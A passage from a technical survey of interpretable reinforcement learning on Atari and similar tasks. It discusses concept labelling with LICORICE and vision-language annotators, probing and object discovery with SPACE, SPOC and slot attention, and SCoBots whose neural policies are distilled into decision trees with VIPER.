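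The simulator also supplied true labels that aren't included in the budgets. The researchers chose the number of rounds for each budget by comparing rewards and concept errors, and they needed these extra labels to measure the errors. Someone without a simulator would have to obtain them as well.

### Removing one component at a time

LICORICE's three main components are repeated rounds, thinning out similar frames and choosing frames by disagreement. Ye and colleagues removed each in turn in every environment except Pong. The cells again show reward and concept error.

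| Version | CartPole | DoorKey | DynamicObstacles | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% (0.02) | 99% (5%) | 99% (0%) | 100% (5%) |
| One round only | 53% (0.08) | 99% (9%) | 100% (0%) | 98% (14%) |
| No thinning | 97% (0.03) | 78% (20%) | 98% (0%) | 100% (4%) |
| No choice by disagreement | 91% (0.02) | 82% (16%) | 58% (0%) | 99% (9%) |

Using a single round halves the reward in CartPole, which supports the concern about early labels. It barely reduces the reward in the other three environments, although it nearly triples the concept error in Boxing.

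Thinning matters most in DoorKey. The researchers measured how varied the labelled frames were by averaging the distance between each frame's concept values and those of its ten nearest neighbours. Without thinning, this distance fell from 1.12 to 0.25 in DoorKey, but only from 7.20 to 6.53 in Boxing.

The 58% in DynamicObstacles is odd, because the concept error there is zero. The standard deviation is 53 percentage points, about what five runs would produce if three succeeded and two failed completely. The failed agents may have stood still, which avoids the penalty for hitting an obstacle. The researchers measured concept errors on the frames that each agent encountered, and an agent that never moves encounters easy ones. This result comes from only five runs, so it is weak evidence that choosing by disagreement matters in this environment.

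### GPT-4o as the annotator

Ye and colleagues then replaced the simulator's labels with answers from GPT-4o. They described the screen and its coordinate system in the prompt and asked for each concept in turn.

| Environment | Error in GPT-4o's labels | Error of the trained predictor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6% |
| DoorKey | 30% | 31% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 13% | 13% | 88% |
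| Boxing | 82% | 98% | 22% |
| Pong | 87–88% | 71% | 13% |

In the two MiniGrid tasks, the predictor was about as inaccurate as its labels. LICORICE treats every label as correct, so the predictor learns GPT-4o's consistent mistakes along with its correct answers. More labels didn't reliably help. In Boxing, the reward fell from 34% with 1,000 labels to 22% with 3,000.

Strict scoring explains only part of GPT-4o's errors. In DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, compared with 50% for random guessing. It also estimated motion poorly. In CartPole, its squared error was 0.01 for both the cart's position and the pole's angle, but 0.31 and 0.63 for their velocities, which require comparing several frames.

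### Measurements of newer models

Later tests suggest that vision-language models have improved since GPT-4o, but they also show how much the result depends on the set-up.

In *See, Symbolize, Act*, Baghel and Chopra (2026) asked three models to draw boxes around the objects in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They compared the answers with OCAtari's object lists on 100 frames per game, chosen to include difficult cases. They measured F1 and the overlap between each predicted box and the true one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

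| Model | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Even a slight position error greatly reduces overlap when an object is small. For a ball 2 pixels wide and 4 pixels high, a box one pixel too far left shares only 4 of the 12 pixels that it and the correct box cover together, an overlap of 0.33.

Enlarging the frames from the console's original resolution to 1,280 by 720 pixels raised Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 in Pong from 0.28 to 0.58. Ye and colleagues' Pong prompt describes frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so the small images may partly explain GPT-4o's poor result.

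Baghel and Chopra also had the models play using the positions they had extracted. Claude 4 Sonnet's score in Pong rose from −16 with the picture alone to −3 when its own coordinates were added, close to the −1 it reached with coordinates read from the game's memory. In Space Invaders, adding GPT-4o's own coordinates lowered its score from 130 to 65. Each result is an average of only two runs, but the pattern fits the difference in detection accuracy.

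Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better in another test. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew coordinate axes on the Pong frames and gave full credit for any position within a distance of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.5 out of 100, GPT-4.1 scored 75.4 and o3 scored 64.6. An error of up to 10 still shows roughly where the ball is, but it is too large for estimating velocity from two successive frames.

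The most recent Atari test, *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), gives newer models multiple-choice questions about frames from ten games, such as whether the player is to the left or right of a target. It doesn't ask for coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the questions about single frames correctly, but only 60% to 69% of those about motion. GPT-5.4 scored 91% on single frames and 73% to 74% on motion. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate on single frames, at 61% to 65%. There were only 20 questions of each kind, so differences of a few points mean little.

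Fu and colleagues also found that including earlier frames can make a model worse at locating objects in the current one. They retested cases where a model had given wrong object positions during play. The error persisted in 39% of cases when the model received the full history, but in only 11% when it received the current frame alone. This suggests having a model label positions one frame at a time and calculating velocities from those labels.

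Training a model on a particular game can remove most of the remaining errors. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), a vision-language model adapted to a version of Pac-Man transcribed screenshots cell by cell and got 37,797 of 37,800 cells right. The screenshots were new, but all showed the same familiar map, and naming the contents of a cell requires less precision than locating a ball to the pixel.

There appears to be no published measurement of how accurately the models released in 2026 locate objects in Atari frames. If they are accurate enough, the cost of labelling should be less of an obstacle than it once was, because LICORICE needs thousands of labels rather than the millions needed for joint training.

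### Generating the labels with a program

A vision-language model can also write a program that does the labelling. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a system of this kind called iTRACE and tests it on Atari Skiing, a grid world and a driving simulator. In Skiing, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o looks at example frames and proposes useful concepts, such as the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree.
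2. A segmentation model called Segment Anything divides each frame into regions.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code that picks out the relevant regions and calculates the concept values. The researchers request 50 versions and keep the one whose output is most common.
4. The code labels 10,000 frames, and a small network learns to predict the values directly from the image, using 7,000 of the frames for training and the rest for validation and testing.

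The small network is necessary because segmentation is far too slow for training an agent. The network runs about 20,000 times faster than the code it replaces. Its errors on the test frames were small, but the test compared its predictions with the code's output, not with the skier's true position. If the code labels a decoration as the skier, a network that copies the mistake has no measured error. Such mistakes are possible, since some of the example segmentations in Skiing had the wrong labels.

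Writing the code remains difficult for newer models. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write programs that extract the game state from the screen in 16 browser games, none of them Atari games. The models averaged 0.46 out of 1 on the observation score, which combines reading the screen with turning the result into useful quantities, and the best models reached 0.53. Programs for Atari could be easier to write, because OCAtari's colour filter finds most objects with simple rules about colour and location.

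### Treating labels as noisy hints

If some labels are bound to be wrong, an alternative is to design an agent that relies on them less. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot arms. Its concepts are masks, images that mark which pixels belong to an object such as a microwave's door handle. A language model identifies the object from the task description, and a vision-language system called Grounded-SAM2 produces the mask.

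The agent doesn't receive the mask as an input. It turns the camera image into an embedding, a list of unlabelled numbers, and uses this to choose its actions. During training, it also has to reconstruct the mask from the embedding, which encourages the embedding to include information about the object. The reconstruction error then serves as a bonus reward:

training reward = task reward + k × min(reconstruction error, 1)

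Here k is a constant. The error should be larger for unfamiliar views of the object, so the bonus encourages the arm to explore around the object. After training, the agent no longer needs Grounded-SAM2.

Mao and colleagues tested CDE on five simulated tasks: opening a microwave, turning a knob, flipping a switch, opening a cabinet and lifting a block. The masks were often poor. Their average overlap with the true masks was 0.91 for the block but 0.23 for the microwave and less than 0.01 for the knob. CDE still did better than the alternatives in every task except the cabinet. When the researchers added noise until the masks were only 25% accurate, CDE succeeded at least 70% of the time in every task, while an agent that received the masks as input dropped to 30% in the switch task. With a policy trained only in simulation, a real arm lifted the block in 8 of 10 attempts.

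The artificial noise flipped pixels at random, and such errors tend to cancel out over many frames. When a system repeatedly marks the wrong object, its errors are consistent and harder to average out. The results with Grounded-SAM2's masks are therefore better evidence of how well CDE works with a real annotator.

Mao and colleagues did not test CDE on Atari games, and much of its advantage may not carry over. Without any bonus reward, its average success rate fell from 88% to 44%. The bonus helps because the camera is on the robot's wrist and the object often goes out of view, whereas a Pong agent can nearly always see the ball and both paddles.

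CDE also tolerates bad labels because it has no concept bottleneck. Its embedding can encode anything in the image, so the policy can work around a wrong mask. A person can see from the reconstructed mask roughly where the agent has located the handle, but correcting the mask wouldn't correct the embedding that determines the action.

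## Finding objects in pixels without labels

LICORICE needs thousands of labelled frames, and iTRACE needs a program that can produce them. An agent with neither has only the screens and their order. Some researchers train a network on unlabelled screens and test whether its internal numbers contain the positions of objects. Others design the network so that it has to describe each screen as a set of objects.

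### Linear probes

Anand and colleagues created the AtariARI labels to test encoders, which are networks that turn each screen into a shorter list of numbers (256 in their study). They trained most of the encoders without labels and froze them. They then trained a linear probe for each variable, such as the ball's height. The probe gives every possible value c a score and predicts the value with the highest one:

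score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

Here h is the encoder's list of numbers, and w_c and b_c are weights that the probe learns from 35,000 labelled frames. The probe has to be simple because a large network could learn to find the ball by itself, and its success would reveal little about the encoder.

The table gives F1 scores on frames from a random agent, averaged over 22 games. A baseline that always guesses the most common value scores between 0.12 and 0.14 on these four kinds of variable.

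| Encoder | What it learns to do | Small objects | Player's object | Other objects | Scores, clocks and lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing: its weights are random | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Autoencoder | Compress a screen and redraw it | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Pixel prediction | Draw the next screen | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| CPC | Pick out a later screen from several candidates | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
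| ST-DIM | Pick out the next screen, one patch at a time | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Supervised | Predict the labels | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The scoring is strict, since the probe's prediction of a byte's value counts as an error if it is off by just one. Even so, small objects such as balls and missiles are clearly the hardest to recover.

Encoders that redraw the screen can miss small objects because these objects cover so few pixels. A ball 2 pixels wide and 4 pixels high covers 8 of the screen's 33,600 pixels, so an autoencoder that leaves it out still gets 99.98% of the picture right.

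Encoders trained to pick out a later screen can fail for a different reason. Boxing shows a clock with the time remaining, and an encoder can recognise the next screen from the clock alone. Predictions from CPC's output had an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but only 0.04 for either boxer's height on the screen.

ST-DIM, which Anand and colleagues designed, reduces this problem by comparing small patches, most of which don't contain the clock. For each patch, it minimises:

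loss = −log( exp f(x_t, x_{t+1}) / Σ exp f(x_t, x\*) )

The function f scores how well the current frame x_t matches a patch. The sum covers the patch from the true next frame and patches from the same place in other frames. The loss is small only if the true patch gets a much higher score than the others. With ST-DIM, F1 for the boxers' heights rose to 0.37 and 0.38, and F1 for the clock was still 0.92. (*State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023) continued this line of work with an encoder that has several output heads, tested with linear probes on 19 of the games.)

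Finding object positions this way still requires labels. The encoder learns without them, but it doesn't identify what its 256 numbers represent, so a probe needs labelled frames to extract the ball's position. Anand and colleagues used seven times as many labelled frames as LICORICE used in Pong.

### Why a decodable position may go unused

The untrained encoder has an average F1 of 0.44 over the 22 games, although it chooses no actions. Decoding a position from a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses that position.

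When Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. A probe could therefore accurately predict the ball's height in those frames by detecting the paddle instead of the ball.

An agent can also play perfectly when a probe recovers little information about the game state from its network. Anand and colleagues probed PPO agents after 50 million frames of training. The Pong agent averaged a perfect 21 points, yet a probe of its internal activations had an F1 of only 0.09, about the same as for an untrained network (0.10). Across all games, F1 was 0.27 for the trained agents and 0.38 for the untrained network. The Pong agent must encode something about where to move, but "the ball is above the paddle" is enough for that, without an exact height. Anand and colleagues describe this result as preliminary.

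To test whether a network uses a position, we have to change the position inside the network and observe the effect. Zhang (2026) tried this with two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* A world model is a network that learns to predict the next screens, so that an agent can practise on predictions instead of the real game.

Zhang first trained linear probes and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the ball in Pong, R² was 0.97 with IRIS and 0.98 with DIAMOND. In Breakout, IRIS reached 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position but only 0.58 for its height. R² for Breakout's paddle was above 0.99, but a probe on the raw pixels did just as well, so we can learn little about the model from this result.

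An R² of 0.97 for the ball's height can still leave a typical error of about 8 pixels, half the height of a paddle. If the height is spread evenly over a court 160 pixels high, its standard deviation is about 46 pixels, and the typical error is √(1 − 0.97) × 46 ≈ 8 pixels.

Zhang then pushed the internal state of IRIS in the direction that the probe associates with an object's position:

h′ = h + αw

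Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the push. In Breakout, larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these positions.

This evidence is fairly weak. A larger push in almost any direction should change the output more, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions. The test measures only how much the predictions change, not whether the predicted ball moves to the right place. And the predictions are of screens, so the test couldn't show which positions an agent uses to choose its actions.

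Sparse autoencoders are a more recent tool for this kind of inspection. They translate a network's internal numbers into a code in which only a few entries are active at a time, in the hope that each entry corresponds to one recognisable thing. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to an agent that selects shapes and buckets in a puzzle game. It also trains the code to predict the agent's action scores, which favours information relevant to the agent's behaviour. There appears to be no published study of this kind on Atari agents.

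### How SPACE and SPOC find objects

Object discovery methods produce a list of objects directly. SPACE, published in 2020, learns to do this by redrawing screens from parts. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, used it as follows:

1. The network divides the screen into a grid of 16 by 16 cells.
2. For each cell, it estimates whether an object is present, where the object's box is, and a code for what the object looks like.
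3. It draws the background separately and then draws each object into its box.
4. Training reduces the difference between the drawing and the real screen.

A penalty stops the network from filling the screen with boxes. The assumed probability p that a cell contains an object starts at 0.1 and gradually falls to 10⁻¹⁰ during training. The penalty for declaring an object with certainty is −ln(p), so it rises from 2.3 to 23. An object is worth declaring only if it improves the drawing by more than the penalty. A ball of a few pixels improves it very little, so SPACE has much the same difficulty with small objects as the autoencoder.

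SPOC adds two training signals to SPACE, motion and continuity. To detect motion, Grandien and colleagues' version takes the most common value of each pixel over 100 frames as the background and subtracts it from the current frame. Whatever remains has probably moved, and this guides where the network puts its boxes. The continuity signal pushes the codes for the same object in successive frames closer together and the codes for different objects further apart.

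Motion is a useful hint but can be misleading. *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an earlier motion-based method that failed in Beam Rider, a space shooter. The network learned to pick out the game's moving beams of light, which are only decoration, and ignored the much smaller enemies. Background subtraction would also remove objects that never move, such as the ladders in Kangaroo.

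### How slot attention differs

Slot attention has no grid and no boxes. It starts with a fixed number of slots, each of which is a list of numbers, and lets them compete for parts of the image. Each slot j has a match score m_ij with each image location i, and its share of that location is:

share of slot j = exp(m_ij) / Σ_k exp(m_ik)

The sum covers all the slots, so the shares for one location add up to 1. If three slots have match scores of 3, 1 and 0 for a location, they receive about 84%, 11% and 4% of it. Each slot then updates its numbers using the locations where it has a large share, and the process repeats a few times. Ideally, one slot ends up with the background and each of the others with one object.

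SPACE outputs the coordinates of a box, which someone can check against the screen. A slot has no entry for position, and its numbers are as unreadable as any other encoder's, although the attention shares map the parts of the image it draws on. The order of the slots is also arbitrary, so the ball could be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next unless the designer prevents this.

### Detection scores on seven games

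In the OCAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues compared SPACE and SPOC with RAM extraction. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Game | RAM extraction | SPOC | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 90.1 | 70.5 | 24.5 |
| Carnival | 93.7 | 90.6 | 48.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 87.4 | 90.5 | 0.4 |
| Pong | 94.3 | 87.4 | 10.7 |
| River Raid | 95.7 | 76.6 | 45.0 |
| Space Invaders | 96.9 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Tennis | 99.3 | 40.2 | 3.6 |
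| Average | 93.9 | 77.3 | 31.5 |

Motion and continuity make a large difference in Ms. Pac-Man and Pong but none in Space Invaders, where SPACE already did well. SPACE averages 22.1 when Space Invaders is excluded. SPOC scores lowest on Tennis, at 40.2.

SPOC's small lead over RAM extraction in Ms. Pac-Man may only reflect the blinking ghosts, which RAM extraction keeps listing.

### Where the names come from

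Learning to redraw a screen can give an object a box and a code but not a name, so the box isn't yet a concept. A person reading "object at (104, 84)" needs to know whether it is the ball or a paddle, and a function that computes the distance from the ball to the paddle requires the same information.

To name the objects, Grandien and colleagues first group the appearance codes into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm to which they give the number of object types in the game. They then take objects from a small set of frames that OCAtari has labelled, and name each cluster after the most common label among the 24 objects nearest its centre. During play, each new object gets the name of the nearest cluster.

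The number of object types and their names come from OCAtari, so the simulator still has a role, as Grandien and colleagues acknowledge. That role is small because they used only one frame from each of 128 short sequences, and a person could label 128 frames by hand in an afternoon.

Naming objects correctly depends on different types of objects having different codes. Naming worked in Pong and Boxing but not in Skiing, where the classifier labelled many trees as the player. On average, the system found and correctly named about four in five objects in Skiing. An agent that uses a tree's position as the player's will miscalculate the player's distance to other objects.

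### An end-to-end SCoBot

Grandien and colleagues built a version of SCoBots that works from the screen instead of OCAtari's object states, using these components:

- **Object finder:** SPACE with the motion and continuity training, trained on 2,048 sequences of four frames from a random agent. For Pong and Boxing, a hand-written rule discards boxes outside the area of play.
- **Classifier:** the clusters and names described above.
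- **Tracker:** a program that matches each object to the nearest one in the previous frame, so that the agent can calculate velocities. It can fail when objects overlap for several frames.
- **Relation functions:** the same distances, speeds and other relations as in the original SCoBots. If an object is missing, every relation that depends on it becomes 0.
- **Action selector:** a small neural network trained with PPO for 10 million frames, which an algorithm called ECLAIRE then converts into if-then rules.

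Because of how missing objects are handled, a vertical distance of 0 can mean either that the ball is level with the paddle or that the object finder has missed the ball. The paddle should stay still in the first case, but the value gives no guidance in the second.

The researchers tested agents with the full set of concepts and with a smaller set that people had chosen. The table shows the results for action selectors with two hidden layers. The rules in each row come from a network trained on the same source of objects.

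| Action selector | Source of objects | Pong, all concepts | Pong, chosen concepts | Boxing, all concepts | Boxing, chosen concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | OCAtari | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Neural network | Screen | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Rules | OCAtari | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| Rules | Screen | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

For comparison, a pixel agent trained for twice as long scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing.

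In Pong, the neural agents score at most about two points lower with objects found on the screen than with OCAtari's objects. The SCoBots paper's list of chosen concepts leaves out the opponent's paddle, so the agent that uses them presumably can't infer the ball's height from that paddle. Its score of 16.8 is therefore good evidence that the object finder locates the ball well enough for play. But the result is fragile. With one hidden layer instead of two, the agent with the chosen concepts scored 14.6 with OCAtari's objects and −1.0 with objects from the screen. The score of 14.4 for rules was also the only positive one among four versions.

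In Boxing, the same change lowers the neural agents' scores by 28 points or more, although the object finder had a higher F1 there than in Pong. A box counts as correct for F1 if its centre is close enough to the true one, but that margin may be too loose for landing a punch. The boxers also change shape when they punch, which could shift the centres of their boxes. A detection score is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will play with the detector.

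Each agent comes from a single training run, and each average covers only five games, so small differences mean little. The researchers chose the best of five object finders by comparing their output with OCAtari's object lists, a check that requires a simulator.

The resulting agent isn't easy to read either. Grandien and colleagues report that ECLAIRE produces many rules with long lists of conditions, and that rules recommending different actions can apply in the same situation. When that happens, the agent follows the rule with the highest confidence.

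### Simulated detector errors

Delfosse and colleagues simulated detection errors to test how SCoBots cope with them. They gave each object a 5% chance of going undetected and added random errors to its position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. They trained agents with neural action selectors on these noisy object states in nine games. Only the agents in Kangaroo did noticeably worse.

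One possible reason is that Kangaroo has more objects. If each object is independently present in 95% of frames, all three moving objects in Pong are present in 0.95³ = 86% of frames. With 20 objects, all would be present in only 36%.

The noise level was supposed to reflect SPOC's performance, but it looks too low. SPOC's F1 score in Pong is 87.4%, so it misses about 13% of the objects if missed objects and false detections are equally common. It does far worse in Tennis.

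A more serious difference is that the simulated errors are independent from one frame to the next, so the chance of losing the ball three times in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A real detector is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly, for example whenever the ball passes in front of something else. An agent can recover from losing the ball for one frame by using its next position, but not from losing it every time the ball approaches the paddle. Random position errors also average zero, while a detector may misplace an object in the same direction every time the object looks a certain way.

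In Boxing, simulated noise barely affected the agents, but a real object finder reduced Grandien and colleagues' best comparable score from 93 to 65. This suggests that the difference between simulated and real errors matters, though the two studies also differ in training length and other details. A better test would record a real detector's errors during play and apply them in the same order and situations, instead of drawing new ones at random.

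### Segmentation models on Atari frames

General-purpose segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to an object, have improved a great deal since SPACE and SPOC appeared several years ago. iTRACE uses one of them, Segment Anything, in the Atari game Skiing. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) combines FastSAM and DeAot on Atari games and describes the results as accurate in most cases, illustrated with five frames from each game.

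The broadest test is in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025). For its system, OC-STORM, a person marks the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames per game. A model trained on natural video, either SAM2 or Cutie, then tracks those objects in every later frame. OC-STORM still needs labels, but hundreds of times fewer than LICORICE needs in Pong.

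In tests on 26 Atari games, the models consistently identified all the relevant objects in 13, including Pong, Boxing, Kangaroo and Seaquest. Detection was incomplete in the other 13, which include Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man. The models often confuse identical objects because they were designed mainly to follow one object at a time. They also have no good way to represent walls and open paths.

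The table compares OC-STORM, a world model, with STORM, the same kind of model without the object information. Both learned from only 100,000 steps of play.

| Games | STORM | OC-STORM with Cutie |
|---|---|---|
| 13 games with reliable detection | 148% | 186% |
| 13 games with incomplete detection | 81% | 83% |
| All 26 games, mean | 114% | 135% |
| All 26 games, median | 42.5% | 43.8% |

These are human-normalised scores. Object information helped on average in games where the models could find the objects. It did little harm in other games, partly because OC-STORM also receives the ordinary screen. The median barely changed, so a few games account for much of the gain in the mean.

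Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of detection failures by randomly blanking objects in Pong and Boxing, and scores improved as fewer objects went missing. As in the SCoBots test, the failures were independent of what was happening in the game. No published work appears to compare SAM2 or Cutie with SPOC using F1 on the same games, so it isn't clear how much of the gap to RAM extraction they close.

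### What a person can read in an object-centric world model

OC-STORM gives its policy a list of numbers for each object, taken from inside the segmentation model, instead of coordinates. Each list has 2,048 numbers with Cutie and 256 with SAM2. To check whether these lists include positions, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to redraw Boxing screens from the lists for the two boxers. The boxers appeared in the right places and poses, so the lists do include positions, but no single number can be read as "40 pixels from the left".

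The segmentation model produces a mask for each object, so a person can see which pixels the model assigned to the ball. A program could calculate the centre of the mask and pass it on as a readable position. However, when the researchers gave STORM the masks instead of the lists, its average score fell to 107%, slightly below its score without object information. They blame the masks' low resolution and noise. Coordinates calculated from full-size masks might avoid some of these problems, but the researchers didn't test this.

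Two world models from 2026 use slots and need no marked frames. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) introduced ObjectZero in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*. ObjectZero plans by predicting how each slot will change after an action, and it did about as well as a similar planner without slots on two simulated robot tasks. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) followed with COMET in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Across eight tasks, none of them Atari games, COMET on average learned faster early in training than the methods they compared it with.

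Both systems learn their slots from screens that a random agent produced and then freeze the slot extractor. In Atari, this would leave out objects that appear only in later levels. Both also carry the slots over from one frame to the next, so each slot tends to stay with the same object.

COMET lets a person inspect slightly more than ObjectZero does. It gives each slot a relevance score between 0 and 1, which controls how much that slot can influence the choice of action. Together with a map of where each slot attends, the scores could show that an agent's decision depended mostly on a particular block. The researchers call them "causality scores" but caution that they are learned weights and don't establish cause and effect.

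The map and the score don't show which of the block's properties the agent used, such as its position, colour or speed. A linear probe could be trained to predict the position from the slot's numbers, but this would again require labelled frames.

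## Readable policies built on object concepts

An agent that receives exact object positions is still unreadable if a neural network chooses its moves. The network in a SCoBot has only two hidden layers of 64 units, but with 36 concept values for the three objects in Pong as input and six joystick actions as output, it has about 6,900 adjustable weights. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all 36 values, so the gap between ball and paddle is immediately combined with 35 other numbers. A person can change the gap by hand and watch the action change, but can't find a rule in the weights.

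### Copying a network into a tree

Delfosse and colleagues therefore replace the network once it has learned to play. Their SCoBots have three parts, which they can train or change separately:

1. An object extractor turns the screen into an object state. In the main experiments, OCAtari supplies this from the console's memory.
2. Relation functions compute distances, speeds and similar concepts.
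3. An action selector chooses the move. PPO first trains the small network for this job, and an algorithm called VIPER then copies the network into a decision tree.

Training the tree directly would be harder. PPO improves a network through many tiny changes to its weights, but a comparison in a tree is either there or not. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that an existing method for learning trees by reinforcement failed even in CartPole. They introduced VIPER, which works in rounds:

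1. The network plays, and VIPER records each state with the action the network chose.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the records, choosing important states more often.
3. A standard algorithm called CART fits a tree to the training set. It repeatedly adds the comparison that best separates the actions.
4. The tree plays. VIPER records the states it reaches and the actions the network would have chosen there.
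5. VIPER adds these to the earlier records and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The tree has to play in step 4 because its mistakes lead to situations that the network never reaches. Grandien and colleagues instead trained their if-then rules on 50,000 examples from the network's play, with a quarter of the actions chosen at random, and never let the rules play during training. This may be partly why, with the full set of concepts, their rules played Pong so much worse than the network they came from.

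In step 2, the importance of a state is the difference between the value of the network's play and that of the worst action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

If "up" is worth 0.6 and "down" −0.7 as the ball approaches, the state's weight is the difference, 1.3. If the ball is moving away and the actions are worth 0.30 and 0.28, the weight is 0.02, so VIPER samples the first state 65 times as often.

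Bastani and colleagues derive this weight from an exact result. In a game of fixed length, the tree's expected loss compared with the network is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, tree's action) over the states the tree encounters. The weight uses the worst action because nobody knows in advance which wrong action the tree might take. Their performance guarantee, however, applies to a related algorithm and not to decision trees.

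PPO doesn't produce Q values, so for PPO agents VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. A state where the most likely action has a probability of 98% and the least likely has 1% gets a weight of 4.6. If the probabilities are 36% and 31%, the weight is 0.15. The weight measures the network's confidence, which may differ from how much the choice of action matters.

It isn't clear how much the weighting helps. Bastani and colleagues report trees about ten times smaller than those from an older method without it. But in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found that trees of the same size played the original Atari Pong about equally well with either method. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't perform as well as possible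 for their size. VIPER is still widely used, and *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts it to games with several learning agents.

### Reading a single decision

In one Skiing frame, the deciding comparison in a SCoBot's tree is whether the left flag of the next gate is more than 15 pixels to the right of the skier. It is, so the agent steers right. This makes sense because the skier would otherwise pass outside the gate. A person can check the distance on the screen and work out when the decision would change.

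The full tree is harder to read. Delfosse and colleagues don't give tree sizes in their main results, but Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, print a complete SCoBot tree for Pong. It has 31 comparisons and 32 endpoints, and the longest path takes ten comparisons. One of the shortest paths is:

- The ball's previous horizontal position is greater than 1.24.
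- The paddle's height minus the ball's height is at most −0.54.
- The same difference is also at most −0.88.
- Press left.

These numbers have been rescaled from pixels, and pressing left in Pong moves the paddle down. The path therefore means that if the ball is far to the right and the paddle is well above it, the paddle should move down. Other comparisons can't be translated this way. One subtracts the ball's horizontal position from the paddle's vertical position, and another subtracts the ball's earlier vertical position from its earlier horizontal one. Four comparisons make no difference because both answers lead to the same action.

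### Scores in nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and pixel agents for 20 million frames in nine games, with three training runs each. The unguided SCoBots used all the concepts and the game's own rewards. For the guided SCoBots, a person removed concepts that seemed unnecessary and added rewards in some games.

| Game | Guided SCoBot | Unguided SCoBot | Pixel agent | Random play | Human reference |
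|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137 | 107 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
| Boxing | 69 | 97 | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

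Comparing the unguided agents with the pixel agents is fairer, because neither had human help. The unguided agents' average score is higher in seven games, equal in Skiing and slightly lower in Freeway. Some differences, such as the five points in Bowling, are well within the variation between runs. The unguided agents have large leads in Asterix and Kangaroo, but the pixel agents scored poorly in both games compared with how pixel agents did in the older versions.

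Guidance helped most in Skiing, where the unguided agents and the pixel agents both did worse than random play. It lowered the score in Boxing by 28 points, probably because the guided agent no longer received the boxers' earlier positions and so couldn't tell how they were moving.

It is not entirely certain which of these scores belong to trees. In their main chart, Delfosse and colleagues label the guided agents as trees and apparently the unguided ones as neural networks, but they don't repeat the labels with the scores. If the same labels apply, the guided column is the evidence that trees can play well, and the difference between the columns would reflect both the guidance and replacing the network with a tree.

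### Why trees need relations

Delfosse and colleagues also removed the relation functions and left only the properties of individual objects. The trees did worse in six of the nine games, but the neural networks did noticeably worse only in Seaquest. We would expect this difference, since a network can subtract one position from another and an ordinary tree can't.

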